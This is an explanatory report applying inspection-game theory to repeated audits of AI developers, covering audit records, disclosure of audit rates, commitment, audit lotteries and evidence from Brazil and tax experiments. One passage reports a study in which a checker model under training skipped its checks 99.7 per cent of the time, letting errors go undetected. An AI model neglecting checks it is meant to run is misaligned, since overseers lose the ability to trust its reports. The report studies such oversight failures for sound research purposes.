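# Disclosure of audit records in repeated inspection of AI developers

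## What an audit record contains and how an inspection game works

An audit of an AI developer is an outside examination of whether the company follows a rule or keeps its own promises. An auditor might ask whether the company ran the safety tests it had announced before releasing a model, or whether it protects its models against theft as well as it claims. Governance frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, increasingly rely on such audits, as Staufer, Reuel and colleagues note in *Audit Cards* (2025). Audits have to be repeated because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can mislead within days or weeks.

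An inspector who oversees the same few developers year after year builds up a file on each of them. A disclosure policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets which parts of the file each party sees and when. The developer could learn from its file how often the inspector actually audits it, a later inspector could learn which developers to distrust, and rivals and the public could learn which developers broke the rules. Each of these disclosures changes what developers expect in the coming year, and a developer that expects few audits has less reason to comply.

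Comparing such policies requires knowing what the file contains and how expectations affect compliance. Game theorists have studied the second question since the 1960s, at first for arms control treaties, using models called inspection games. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources decides when to audit, and the audited party decides whether to violate a rule it would gain from breaking. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, lists tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution among the later applications.

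### The parts of the record and the people who read it

The audit record is what the inspector keeps about an audit. It has six parts, and a reader can work out something different from each.

| Part of the record | Example for an AI developer | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| That the audit took place | The inspector examined this company this year | How often the inspector audits |
| Date | The second week of March | How long ago the last visit was, and whether visits follow a pattern |
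| Scope | Protection of the model against theft, but not the company's own internal use of it | Which conduct nobody examined |
| Method | Staff interviews and direct access to the model, or questions sent through the public website | How likely the audit was to find a violation |
| Finding | None, or a named violation | Whether the company complied, as far as the audit could establish |
| Sanction | A fine, or an order to withdraw a product | What a violation costs in practice |

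People who ask for an audit's results usually mean its finding, which is hard to interpret without the rest of the record. A clean audit, one that reports no violation, is strong evidence if the inspector had full access but weak evidence if the inspector had only an afternoon to examine a public website. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published evaluation reports on AI systems, dated 2023 to 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators examined and 1.15 on how they examined it, but only 0.35 on the access and resources they had and 0.15 on how the company or agency chose and paid them. Readers could see what the evaluators had looked for but had little basis for judging how likely they were to find it.

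The record also has to distinguish a year with a clean audit from a year with no audit. A list of violations is blank in both cases. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) bases a model of repeated auditing on this distinction. A clean audit is evidence about both the company's conduct and the inspector's ability to carry out audits, whereas a year without an audit is evidence only about the inspector.

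Four audiences have an interest in the record. The audited developer wants to know how closely the inspector is watching it. The next inspector, who may be a successor in the same agency or another auditing firm, has to decide where to look first. Rival developers can use the record to estimate their own chances of an audit. The public, including customers, investors and insurers, wants to know whom to trust. Current proposals mostly base each reader's access on how far that reader can be trusted with secrets. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and in some cases to regulators, and a summarised or redacted version to everyone else. Staufer and colleagues treat the question of who should see their audit cards as outside their paper's scope. Confidentiality is a real constraint, but a policy's designer cannot use it to predict how developers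 will behave after reading what is disclosed to them.

### Overt and covert audits

How much a disclosure policy can control depends on whether the developer noticed the audit. The developer notices an overt audit but may not notice a covert one. With AI systems, whether an audit can be covert depends mainly on the access the inspector needs. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and send it test questions, which the developer may never distinguish from those of ordinary customers. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products, so an inspector could in principle do much of this testing covertly. Some developers also publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), which an inspector can download and study unnoticed. To examine unpublished weights, read internal safety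 records or interview staff, the inspector needs the company's cooperation, so the company knows about the audit.

The two kinds of audit also catch different violations. An inspector working from outside can check whether a released model refuses requests it is supposed to refuse, but not how the company uses an unreleased model internally or who can copy the weights. Covert tests have almost no chance of finding violations of rules on matters like these, however many the inspector runs.

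After an overt audit, the developer knows when the visit took place and roughly what method the inspector used. Under the disclosure policy, the inspector can still withhold the finding and keep the whole visit secret from rivals and the public. The developer doesn't learn of a covert audit that found nothing unless the inspector chooses to disclose it, but a sanction reveals the covert audit that led to it. A developer that faces only covert audits may therefore learn only of the ones that went badly for it.

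### One inspector, one developer, one period

The simplest inspection game has a single period. The developer chooses whether to comply or violate, the inspector chooses whether to audit, and neither sees the other's choice first. Lukyanov sets out the payoffs with six quantities. The developer gains g from an undetected violation and incurs a penalty f for a detected one. An audit costs the inspector c. The inspector loses l from an undetected violation and earns a reward r for detecting one, which might be professional credit or harm averted. The detection probability d is the chance that an audit finds a violation when one has occurred. For now, an audit is assumed never to accuse a developer that complied.

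As an example, let g = 1, f = 4, d = 0.9, c = 0.3, r = 1 and l = 1. These values come from one of Lukyanov's examples, except that the detection probability is lower here. They keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real developer or inspector. The table gives the average payoffs in each of the four cases.

| | Inspector audits | Inspector does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer: 0. Inspector: −c = −0.3 | Developer: 0. Inspector: 0 |
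| Developer violates | Developer: (1 − d)g − df = −3.5. Inspector: dr − (1 − d)l − c = 0.5 | Developer: g = 1. Inspector: −l = −1 |

In every cell of this table, one player would do better by switching. If the inspector is sure to audit, the developer complies, since 0 is better than −3.5. But the inspector loses 0.3 by auditing a complying developer, so the inspector prefers not to audit. If the inspector doesn't audit, the developer violates and gains 1, and then the inspector wants to audit again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives two conditions for this cycle. Auditing a violator must be worth its cost, which holds here because d(r + l) = 1.8 exceeds c = 0.3. Violating must also be worse for the developer than complying when an audit is certain, which holds because df = 3.6 exceeds (1 − d)g = 0.1.

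When both conditions hold, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side wants to move) is a mixed one, in which each side acts unpredictably with a particular probability. The inspector's probability is the one that leaves the developer with nothing to choose between complying and violating. Let p be the audit probability, the chance as the developer sees it that the inspector audits it in a given period. A violation then comes to light with probability pd, so violating is worth

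(1 − pd)g − pdf = g − pd(g + f).

Complying is worth 0. The two are equal at the deterrence threshold

p* = g / [d(g + f)],

the lowest audit probability at which the developer does at least as well by complying. In the example p* = 1 / (0.9 × 5) = 0.222, or an audit about every four and a half periods.

The same reasoning from the inspector's side gives the violation rate. If the developer violates with probability v, an audit costs c and improves the inspector's position by r + l whenever it catches a violation, which happens with probability vd. Auditing and not auditing are equally good when vd(r + l) = c, so the equilibrium violation rate is

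v = c / [d(r + l)].

In the example, each developer commits a violation with probability 0.3 / (0.9 × 2) = 0.167 per period. With six such developers, there would be an average of one violation and about 1.3 audits per period.

Both rates depend heavily on d. If audits found only half of all violations, the threshold would rise to 0.4 and the violation rate to 0.3. With d below 0.2, the threshold exceeds one, so even an audit in every period would not deter violations. An inspector can usually raise d with a more thorough but more expensive audit. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models this tradeoff for an auditor who chooses how intensively to check whether an AI operator has removed the influence of certain data from a trained model, as privacy law may require. The running example keeps d and the audit cost fixed to isolate the effects of disclosure.

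### Why a larger fine may leave violations where they were

The threshold p* depends only on the developer's payoffs and d, while the violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs and d. Doubling the fine from 4 to 8 therefore lowers p* from 0.222 to 0.123 but leaves the violation rate at 0.167.

The higher fine makes violating worse for developers than complying at the old audit rate, so they comply. The inspector then stops finding violations and audits less often, until the audit probability falls to 0.123, where violating is again as good for the developer as complying. By then the chance that a given violation is detected has fallen from 0.2 to 0.11, and undetected violations have risen slightly, from 0.133 to 0.148 per period.

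Tsebelis (1990) states the result in its title, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, and Tsebelis (1993), *Penalty and Crime*, derives it again in two richer models, one of which gives police and public private information about themselves. The result contradicts the economist Gary Becker's well-known 1968 argument that the cheapest way to deter crime is a very high penalty with very little detection effort. Spengler attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about the inspector. Becker's conclusion holds when the detection rate is set outside the model, but fails when the inspector reacts to what offenders do.

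The result is less general than its title suggests. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector collects the fine, so r = f, and the violation rate falls as fines rise. In the running example, setting r = f gives a violation rate of 0.067 with a fine of 4 and 0.037 with a fine of 8. (Among other problems, an inspector who keeps the fines has an incentive to find violations that did not happen.) *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds Tsebelis's game using findings from mostly British studies of offenders, also concludes that severity may affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for people who keep the law.

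*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mechanism in the training of language models. One model wrote computer programs and a second looked for errors in them, each rewarded for its own part. In the paper's equations, too, a harsher penalty for errors lowers the equilibrium rate of checking, while the rate of good answers depends only on the checker's rewards. In one run with fixed rewards, correct programs became so common that checking was no longer worthwhile for the checker. Midway through training it skipped the check 99.7 per cent of the time, and undetected errors came to dominate. The players were programs under training, so the run does not indicate how quickly a public agency would cut back its checks, but it does show that the feedback can occur in practice without anyone intending it.

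For AI audits, this suggests that a heavy statutory penalty guarantees little when the inspector can decide each year whether an audit is worthwhile. In that case, lowering c or raising d and l improves compliance more than raising f.

### What commitment is worth

Commitment is the inspector's ability to bind itself to an audit rule even when following the rule is no longer in its interest. Suppose the inspector announces that it will audit with a probability just above 0.222, and the developer believes it. Violating is then slightly worse for the developer than complying, so it complies. The inspector bears only the cost of the audits, which is 0.3 × 0.222 = 0.067 per period.

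Without commitment, the inspector's expected loss is 0.167 per developer per period. Undetected violations add 0.133 and audits add 0.067, while rewards for detections subtract 0.033. (If detections are not counted as a benefit in themselves, the loss is 0.2.) Commitment reduces the loss by 0.1 per developer per period, which lowers the total across six developers from 1.0 to 0.4. The inspector audits only very slightly more often than before, just enough to make the developer prefer compliance, so the whole reduction comes from the developer's changed conduct.

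The literature calls this inspector leadership. In their survey *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) describe it as the inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it. Von Stengel extends it to a game of many periods, showing that if an inspector with a fixed number of visits commits to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, the inspected party behaves legally for as long as visits remain. Leadership also fits ordinary experience better than the mixed equilibrium does. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter, points out that in practice inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases.

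Fines also become useful again. With a fine of 8, a committed inspector needs an audit probability of only 0.123 and spends 0.037 per period instead of 0.067. A committed inspector no longer reacts to what developers do, which is the situation Becker had in mind.

The promise is hard to keep. Once the developer complies, every audit costs 0.3 and finds nothing, so an inspector with a tight budget will be tempted to skip the next one. If developers foresee this, the announcement has no effect and both sides return to the mixed equilibrium. A law can set a minimum number of audits, or an outside body can choose by lot which developers to audit, but these measures bind only if somebody can check afterwards that the audits took place. That check relies on the most basic entry in the audit record, which is that a visit happened.

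Commitment can also backfire. If an inspector can audit with a probability of only 0.15 and credibly announces this, the developer learns that it gains from violating and does so in every period. The inspector's expected loss is then 0.775, far worse than with no announcement. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, raise another reservation. When enforcement can repair harm as well as deter it, an enforcer may prefer to let the offender move first and then adjust its effort to the violations that have occurred. An AI inspector who can have a faulty model withdrawn before it does much damage is in a somewhat similar position.

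### What changes when the visits repeat

An inspection game has a past to disclose only if it is repeated, and both sides can then remember earlier periods. In the games that von Stengel studies, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspected party can count the visits, so it knows when the last one has happened and can violate safely in every remaining period.

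Each side also learns about the other. A developer does not know whether the inspector has the staff and legal access to carry out its audits. In Lukyanov's model, each period without an audit raises the developer's estimate of the probability that the inspector is weak. After enough such periods the developer violates, even though a capable inspector would by then be trying as hard as it could. The inspector learns only from audits that take place. In the running example, its estimate of the probability that the developer violated in a given period stays at 0.167 without an audit and falls to about 0.02 after a clean one.

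In Lukyanov's model, a detected violation ends the relationship, as it might if a regulator withdrew a licence, and the developer loses whatever it expected to gain later. If those future gains are worth V today, the threshold falls to g / [d(g + f + V)], which is 0.185 in the example when V = 1. Each side also forms its beliefs from what it has seen, so each has a reason to consider its reputation when it acts. A developer may comply for some years partly to earn a run of clean audits, because an inspector who trusts it has less reason to inspect.

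## Whether developers should see how often the inspector audits

In the running example, an inspector gains 0.1 per developer per period if developers believe its announced audit rate. But once they comply, the inspector can save 0.3 by skipping an audit, and developers who don't notice keep complying.

Repeated inspection can make the announced audit rate credible if developers can see the inspector's past audits. Suppose developers comply as long as the record shows the inspector auditing at that rate. If it lapses, they stop believing the announcement and expect it to audit only when an audit is worth its cost in that period. This returns both sides to the mixed equilibrium and raises the inspector's expected loss from 0.067 to 0.167. Developers need not intend this as a punishment, but the inspector must still weigh what it saves by skipping audits now against an extra loss of 0.1 per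 developer in every later period.

### What developers need to see

*The Role of Repetition and Observability in Deterring Insurance Fraud* (Krawczyk, 2009) examines how good the audit record has to be. The inspector in the model is an insurer, and the inspected parties are customers who can file a false claim or hide a risk to get a cheaper policy. The insurer sets the contract, the customer chooses whether to be honest, and the insurer decides whether to audit without knowing the customer's choice. A single encounter has the same kind of mixed equilibrium as the game between inspector and developer.

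Krawczyk then assumes the encounter repeats forever. The insurer cares about the future, but each customer appears once and does whatever pays best at the time. He justifies this assumption by noting that customers can switch insurers. In one Israeli sample, only 70 per cent of car owners renewed with the same insurer. These customers respond only to the audit rate they expect, so the outcome depends on what they know about the insurer's past.

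If customers can see the probability with which the insurer audited in every earlier period, a sufficiently patient insurer can deter all fraud by auditing at the threshold rate. If it ever departs from that rate, customers from then on cheat as often as they would in a single encounter. Krawczyk adds that many other punishments would also work and that a permanent one is probably not the most plausible.

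If customers see which earlier customers the insurer audited, but not the probability behind those choices, the insurer gains nothing from the disclosure. Krawczyk derives this from a theorem that Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin published in 1990, and the running example shows why it holds. To deter violations by auditing at the threshold rate, the inspector must sometimes audit and sometimes not, so it has to be willing to do either. An audit leaves it 0.167 worse off when developers violate at the mixed-equilibrium rate, and 0.3 worse off when they all comply. Better compliance therefore makes auditing less attractive, and only a penalty for *not* auditing could make the inspector indifferent between the two. But even an inspector that keeps its promise doesn't audit a given developer in 78 per cent of periods, and audits none of the six in 22 per cent. Developers who reacted to such gaps would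 punish this inspector as well as one that audits too little, often enough to cancel the whole gain from deterrence.

An insurer with many customers can get round the problem by reporting its audits jointly. Everyone can then check the total without being able to predict which customers it will choose. In Krawczyk's version, the insurer multiplies the number of customers by the threshold rate, rounds down and adds one audit. The rounding adds very little to costs in a large market. With sixty developers, the inspector would do 14 audits per period when an average of 13.3 would be enough. With six, it needs two instead of 1.33, which raises its costs from 0.4 to 0.6 per period. That is still less than the loss of 1.0 without commitment, but it gives up a third of the possible gain, so reporting only the number of audits suits insurance better than an industry with a handful of developers.

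Krawczyk's last case concerns customers who have no reports from the insurer, or who can't trust them. They judge by a small sample of cases, such as a neighbour's claim or a scandal in the news. Complete deterrence is then impossible, because if customers were honest whatever they saw, the insurer could stop auditing unnoticed. Some of those who see few audits must therefore cheat, so each audit may also deter customers who see it. If that extra deterrence were worth 0.1 to the inspector in the running example, an audit would in effect cost 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the violation rate would fall from 0.167 to 0.111. Larger samples never make the insurer worse off, but no small sample gives it the full benefit of commitment.

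An inspector that publishes its own audit count, with nobody to verify it, may be in this last position. Krawczyk suggests that independent bodies such as the American Coalition Against Insurance Fraud exist partly to tell customers about insurers' efforts, which an insurer can't easily do for itself.

### How patient the inspector has to be

The discount factor δ is the weight that the inspector gives to the next period relative to the present one. An extra loss of 0.1 in every later period is worth 0.1δ / (1 − δ) today. If developers observe the audit rate itself, an inspector that stops auditing saves the average cost of 0.067 and incurs that loss. It keeps to the rate when

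0.067 ≤ 0.1δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.4.

In practice nobody observes the audit probability. The nearest substitute is a published lottery, in which the inspector fixes the odds in advance, draws the developers to audit, and lets others check that it visited them, so they can see if it skips an audit. But the inspector is tempted to skip an audit after the draw, when it knows it will lose the full 0.3 by auditing, rather than face a 22 per cent chance of losing it. The condition therefore becomes 0.3 ≤ 0.1δ / (1 − δ), which requires δ ≥ 0.75.

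| What developers see | Discount factor the inspector needs | Inspector's loss per developer per period |
|---|---|---|
| The audit rate itself | 0.4 | 0.067 |
| A published lottery and the audits that followed | 0.75 | 0.067 |
| The total number of audits among six developers | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A small sample of audits | Depends on the sample | Between 0.067 and 0.167 |
| Completed audits only | None is high enough | 0.167 |

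For an official who cares only about what happens while in office, a discount factor of 0.75 corresponds to a one-in-four chance of leaving each period, or four periods in the job on average. Such an official who expects to stay for two periods has a discount factor of 0.5, which is enough if developers observe the rate but not if they observe a lottery.

The lottery figure also assumes that developers never forgive a skipped audit. The inspector gains as much by skipping an audit as it loses from three periods of lost trust, so if developers return to compliance after three periods or fewer, even a very patient inspector will skip. A joint lottery for all six developers can increase the loss from skipping. If one skipped audit destroys the trust of all six, the inspector needs a discount factor of only 0.33 to keep auditing when it has drawn one developer, and 0.5 when it has drawn two.

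The inspector can publish the results of an audit lottery without warning the developers selected. It can deposit a sealed list of their names with an outside body before the period begins and open it afterwards, because developers only have to find out eventually whether the audits happened. Covert audits need this kind of record most, since developers can't tell on their own whether one took place.

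### A reputation built on detections

The same few AI developers face the inspector every year, unlike insurance customers. *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2021) compares repeated inspection of the same parties with inspection of changing parties when the public record contains only detected violations. The inspected parties don't know whether their regulator is "tough" (it always audits) or "strategic" (it audits only when this serves its interests). A period without a detection could mean that the party complied, that the regulator didn't audit or that its audit missed the violation.

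A regulator's reputation works well when each inspected party appears only once. Parties comply if they believe the chance that the regulator is tough is at least g / [d(g + f)]. This is the same formula as the deterrence threshold, and it equals 0.222 in the running example. Below that level, each detection multiplies the belief by 4.5, so three detections in a row raise it from 1 per cent to above the threshold. From then on everyone complies and the strategic regulator stops auditing. Nobody finds out, because only a party that broke the rule could learn that no audit came.

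This permanent compliance without audits does not last when the regulator faces one patient party repeatedly. In Özdoğan and Barlo's model, that party has a very small probability of violating the rules, whether by mistake or to test the regulator. It remembers the violations that went unnoticed, and the regulator can't see what it has concluded from them. It eventually works out that nobody is auditing, so near-perfect compliance cannot last. AI developers resemble this party more closely. For example, a company that has missed an internal safety deadline three times without consequence has evidence about how closely its inspector checks that isn't in any public record.

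The favourable result also fails if regulators are replaced so often that none builds up the reputation needed for full compliance, or if the inspected parties see too little of the record for it to contain the necessary detections. A regulator would therefore want to keep its older detections visible. Özdoğan and Barlo also assume that the regulator would rather audit a compliant party than catch a violator. The running example breaks this assumption by rewarding the inspector for detections. The belief threshold still applies, since it depends only on the developer's payoffs, but the long-run result may not.

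### Public lotteries in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil's comptroller-general has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal funds, holding the draws in public alongside the national lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. After a draw, 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks in each selected municipality examining accounts and public works, and the agency publishes their report online. The average chance of selection in a single lottery was 1.3 per cent, but over a mayor's term it ranged from 8.6 per cent in one state to 26.4 per cent in another.

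Because the lottery sometimes drew the same place twice, Avis and colleagues could compare municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Only chance determined which group a municipality was in, and both groups had the same odds of being drawn. In audits between 2006 and 2013, the previously audited municipalities had about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption. The number of administrative failings, such as badly completed documents, did not differ detectably.

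The results for neighbours are more directly relevant to visibility. Each additional audited neighbour reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5 per cent if it had a local AM radio station and by 10.4 per cent if it had local television. Without local media there was no detectable effect. Apparently, audits elsewhere deterred mayors only if the mayors were likely to hear about them. Radio stations were not placed at random, but the pattern held when the effect was allowed to vary with education, income and urbanisation. *Deterrence through Word of Mouth* (2009) finds something similar for television licence fees. Snowfall affected how much inspectors worked in different places, and where they worked more, compliance rose even among households that had never dealt with an inspector. Both findings fit Krawczyk's case of people who judge by a small sample.

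It is less clear whether the mayors concluded that audits were more frequent than they had thought or that the consequences were worse. An audit raised the likelihood of subsequent legal action by 20 per cent, and Avis and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to the fear of legal costs. They estimated one model in which mayors learn about the probability of an audit and another in which they learn about its costs, but could not distinguish between the two with their data. No municipality faced a secret audit rate, so the study does not directly compare visible and hidden auditing. In a simulation, telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits had only a modest effect, because some mayors would discover that audits were rarer than they had feared.

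A smaller experiment within the same programme comes closer to testing an announced rate. Avis and colleagues report that in May 2009 the comptroller-general told 120 municipalities that it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. Zamboni and Litschig (2015) found that the intervention reduced the share of local procurement processes involving waste or corruption by about 20 per cent. But the announcement coincided with a rise of about 20 percentage points in audit risk, so the result shows that officials respond to a higher rate they know about, but doesn't separate the effect of knowing the rate from the effect of the increase itself.

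In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim report less encouraging results from the same audits. Among bureaucrats, as opposed to elected politicians, they find short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

The agency running the programme held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, depending on the federal budget. Mayors could calculate their odds in a given lottery but not how many lotteries would follow. The public draw made it hard to skip a municipality once its name had come up, but an agency tempted to audit less could still draw fewer names. To make its audit rate credible, an inspector of AI developers would have to commit to the number of draws as well as to their results.

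### Announced audit rates in the laboratory

*Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance Behavior*, a 2006 working paper by Alm, Jackson and McKee, describes an experiment with 326 students at the University of Tennessee, in which only some sessions were told the audit rate beforehand. The students earned money by sorting digits and decided how much of it to report for tax at 35 per cent. A computer audited them at random, and those it caught paid a fine of 150 per cent of the unpaid tax. Each session lasted 30 rounds, with audit rates of 5, 10, 30 or 40 per cent. Some groups also saw the results of the previous round's audits, and others could send one another set messages, true or false, about whether they had been audited and had paid.

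| Average share of income reported | Audit rate announced | Audit rate not announced |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| Results of the last round's audits published | 44.5% | 64.6% |
| Messages between students | 51.6% | 64.9% |

Students who knew the audit rate reported 8 to 20 percentage points less of their income in all three comparisons. Publishing the audit results raised compliance when the rate was secret and lowered it when the rate was known. Yet in a regression on the individual decisions, Alm and colleagues find that official information has a small positive effect overall, of 1.4 points. The regression multiplies the announcement by the audit rate and has no separate term for either, so it cannot distinguish the effect of announcing a rate from the effect of a higher rate. The published version, *Getting the word out* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 2009),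 concludes that tax authorities would do well to announce audit rates in advance, although average compliance in the working paper was lower when the rate was known.

The fines in the experiment are a likely explanation. By the working paper's formula, a student who doesn't mind risk should report everything only if the audit rate is above 67 per cent. If the fine came on top of the unpaid tax, the threshold would be 40 per cent. None of the four rates exceeded 40 per cent, so students who were told the true rate could see that they would earn more on average by cheating. Those who didn't know the rate had to guess it from experience, and an audit in one round raised their compliance in the next by about 11 points. Among students who knew the rate, compliance after an audit was about 2 points lower.

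Each student took part in only one kind of session, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap, and one group had just 32 members. The computer also audited at a fixed rate whatever the students did. It had no budget or reputation to protect, so the experiment did not test whether visibility makes an inspector keep its promise.

The share of violations that audits catch affects which audit rates are worth revealing. In the running example, a published rate of 0.25 deters every developer, but the same rate would encourage violations if audits caught only half of them, because the threshold for deterrence would then be 0.4. Before an inspector publishes its audit rate, it needs a sound estimate of the share its audits catch, and a margin in case the developers' estimate is lower.

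## Whether a developer should know when the next audit can come

An announced audit rate is an average, and a developer may be able to work out when its own risk is lower. Suppose an inspector can visit each company only once per calendar year and visits one of them in March. The company noticed the visit, so it knows nobody will return before January. For those nine months its audit probability is zero, whatever rate the inspector has announced.

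### One audit and two periods

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem for arms control in 1962. In his game, an inspector spreads a fixed number of audits over a larger number of periods. The developer sees each audit as it happens and can violate the rule at most once. An audit always detects a violation committed in the same period but can't find an earlier one. The developer gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 if it never violates, and the inspector's payoffs have the opposite sign.

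Take two periods and one audit. If the inspector audits in period 1, the developer can safely violate in period 2. If the inspector saves the audit, it will use it in period 2, so the developer complies then. The developer's choice in period 1 therefore has these payoffs:

| | Inspector audits in period 1 | Inspector saves the audit for period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates in period 1 | −1 | 1 |
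| Developer waits | 1 | 0 |

If the inspector audits in period 1 with probability p, the developer's expected payoff is 1 − 2p from violating at once and p from waiting. The inspector does best by making these equal, so p = 1/3 and the developer's expected payoff is 1/3.

A developer that can't see whether the inspector has used the audit can only guess which period will go unaudited. The inspector can then choose either period with probability 1/2, which makes the expected value of a violation 0 in both, so the developer does no better than by complying. The inspector carries out exactly one audit whether or not the developer can see it, so the developer's gain of 1/3 comes entirely from knowing whether the audit has been used.

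With three periods and one audit, waiting is worth more than it is with two periods. If the audit comes in period 1, the developer is free to violate later, which is worth 1. If it doesn't, the two-period game remains, which is worth 1/3. When the probability of an audit in period 1 is p, waiting is worth p + (1 − p)/3, and violating at once is still worth 1 − 2p. These are equal at p = 1/4, where the developer expects 1/2. If the developer can't see the audit, the inspector can choose each period with probability 1/3, and the developer expects 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

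In the running example, a developer that violates during an audit loses 3.5 on average instead of 1. The table compares the developer's expected gain under both sets of payoffs, still assuming at most one violation.

| Periods sharing one audit | Dresher's payoffs: audit seen | Dresher's payoffs: audit not seen | Running example: audit seen | Running example: audit not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
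| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

In the running example, one unseen audit in four periods means an audit probability of 0.25 in each period. This is above the deterrence threshold of 0.222, so the developer complies throughout. If the developer sees the audit, its expected gain is 0.4 under the same audit budget.

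### Any number of periods and audits

Von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods n and audits m. Let w(n, m) be the developer's expected gain from a single violation worth 1, and let b be the penalty for a detected violation. In equilibrium the inspector chooses its audit probability p so that complying now and violating now are worth the same:

w(n, m) = p·w(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p)·w(n − 1, m) if the developer complies now,

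w(n, m) = −pb + (1 − p) if it violates now.

The calculation starts from two simple cases. With no audits left the developer violates safely, so w(n, 0) = 1. With an audit available for every remaining period it complies, so w(n, m) = 0 when m is at least n. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and let

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m).

The solution is then

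w(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m) and p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

With one audit, these reduce to w = (n − 1)/(n + b) and p = 1/(n + b). Setting b to 1 or 3.5 gives the "audit seen" columns in the table.

In von Stengel's full version, the developer can plan several violations with different gains, and the game continues after each one the inspector misses. The inspector's audit probability depends only on how many periods and audits remain. With three periods and one audit, for example, a developer that plans two violations worth 1 each expects 3/4, compared with 1/2 if it plans only one, but the inspector still audits in the first period with probability 1/4. The inspector can therefore plan its audits equally well without knowing what happened in the periods it didn't audit.

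If the developer plans only one violation, the inspector does not need to know whether it has already happened undetected. Once it has, nothing the inspector does later matters, so the inspector can always act as if the violation were still to come. With several planned violations, von Stengel shows that the inspector can do without this knowledge only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the developer's gain from it. Under a flat fine, knowing what it had missed would be of some use to the inspector.

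### What leadership leaves unsolved

Under inspector leadership, the inspector commits to these same probabilities, and the developer complies as long as an audit remains. Von Stengel extends this result from work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s.

To measure the gain from commitment, suppose that a detected violation also harms the inspector, half as much as an undetected one, because it shows that deterrence failed. With two periods and one audit, the inspector's expected loss is 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it. With three periods, commitment reduces the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5.

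The developer's expected gain stays at 1/3 with two periods and 1/2 with three, because these are the probabilities that the inspector uses its audit before the last period and leaves a later period in which the developer can safely violate. Leadership prevents violations while an audit is possible, but the developer violates as soon as it sees that none is left. An inspector that wants compliance after an overt audit has to make another audit possible.

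### Keeping another audit possible

One remedy is to audit the developer with the same probability in every period, including the one just after a visit. In the running example, this probability would be slightly above 0.222. The developer would then learn nothing from a visit about when to expect the next one.

*Statistical Constraints* (2014), a paper on scheduling software, includes an example of such a plan. It requires the intervals between inspections of the same site to follow an approximately exponential distribution, the pattern produced by a constant chance of a visit. A plan fails if a statistical test rejects that distribution at the 10 per cent level. An inspector could run the same test on its own past audit dates to see whether its visits had become predictable. But at one audit every four and a half periods, twenty periods give only three or four intervals per developer, too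 few for the test to detect anything but an extreme departure from that distribution.

A constant chance of an audit in each period also makes the number of audits uncertain. In the running example, the inspector would not visit a given developer in 37 per cent of four-period stretches, and would visit it at least twice in 22 per cent. The inspector therefore needs a flexible budget, which is easier to arrange when the budget covers several developers.

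An inspector with a fixed budget can hold an audit in reserve. With three periods and Dresher's payoffs, a second audit reduces the developer's expected gain from 1/2 to 1/7. The reserve audit deters violations only if the inspector is willing to use it soon after an ordinary audit. If the inspector always saves it for an emergency, developers will learn that they can safely commit violations in the months after an audit.

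Covert tests keep the developer from seeing the audit, but only for conduct that an inspector can test from outside. Inspectors can run them between overt visits, so even just after a visit, a company can't be sure that nobody is testing its public products.

The inspector can also change what an audit examines. Dresher assumed that an audit can't find earlier violations, but an AI auditor with access to training logs, security records and staff may be able to. In the running example, if we ignore the delay before discovery, the company has no incentive to commit a violation that has at least a 20 per cent chance of ever being discovered. An audit on a known date would therefore deter violations throughout the preceding period if the auditor could still find at least 20 per cent of them. Whether the auditor could do so depends on how long the company must keep its records and whether it can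 alter them.

### Why models disagree about predictable dates

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers four ways to time reviews of AI developers: at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after events that change the risk, and at random without notice. It warns that a predictable schedule gives a company time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. Reviews after events depend on the developer notifying the evaluators, so a company that reports nothing can expect no such review. The developer may also disagree that an event calls for one. The paper notes that unannounced inspections are standard practice in nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene enforcement.

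Some economists who model repeated inspection recommend making it somewhat predictable. In their models, compliance is usually a lasting condition that takes time to build up or lose, like the security of a company's computer systems. Neglect just after an inspection may then still be visible at the next one, so a known gap between visits gives less opportunity to break the rules than it does in Dresher's game.

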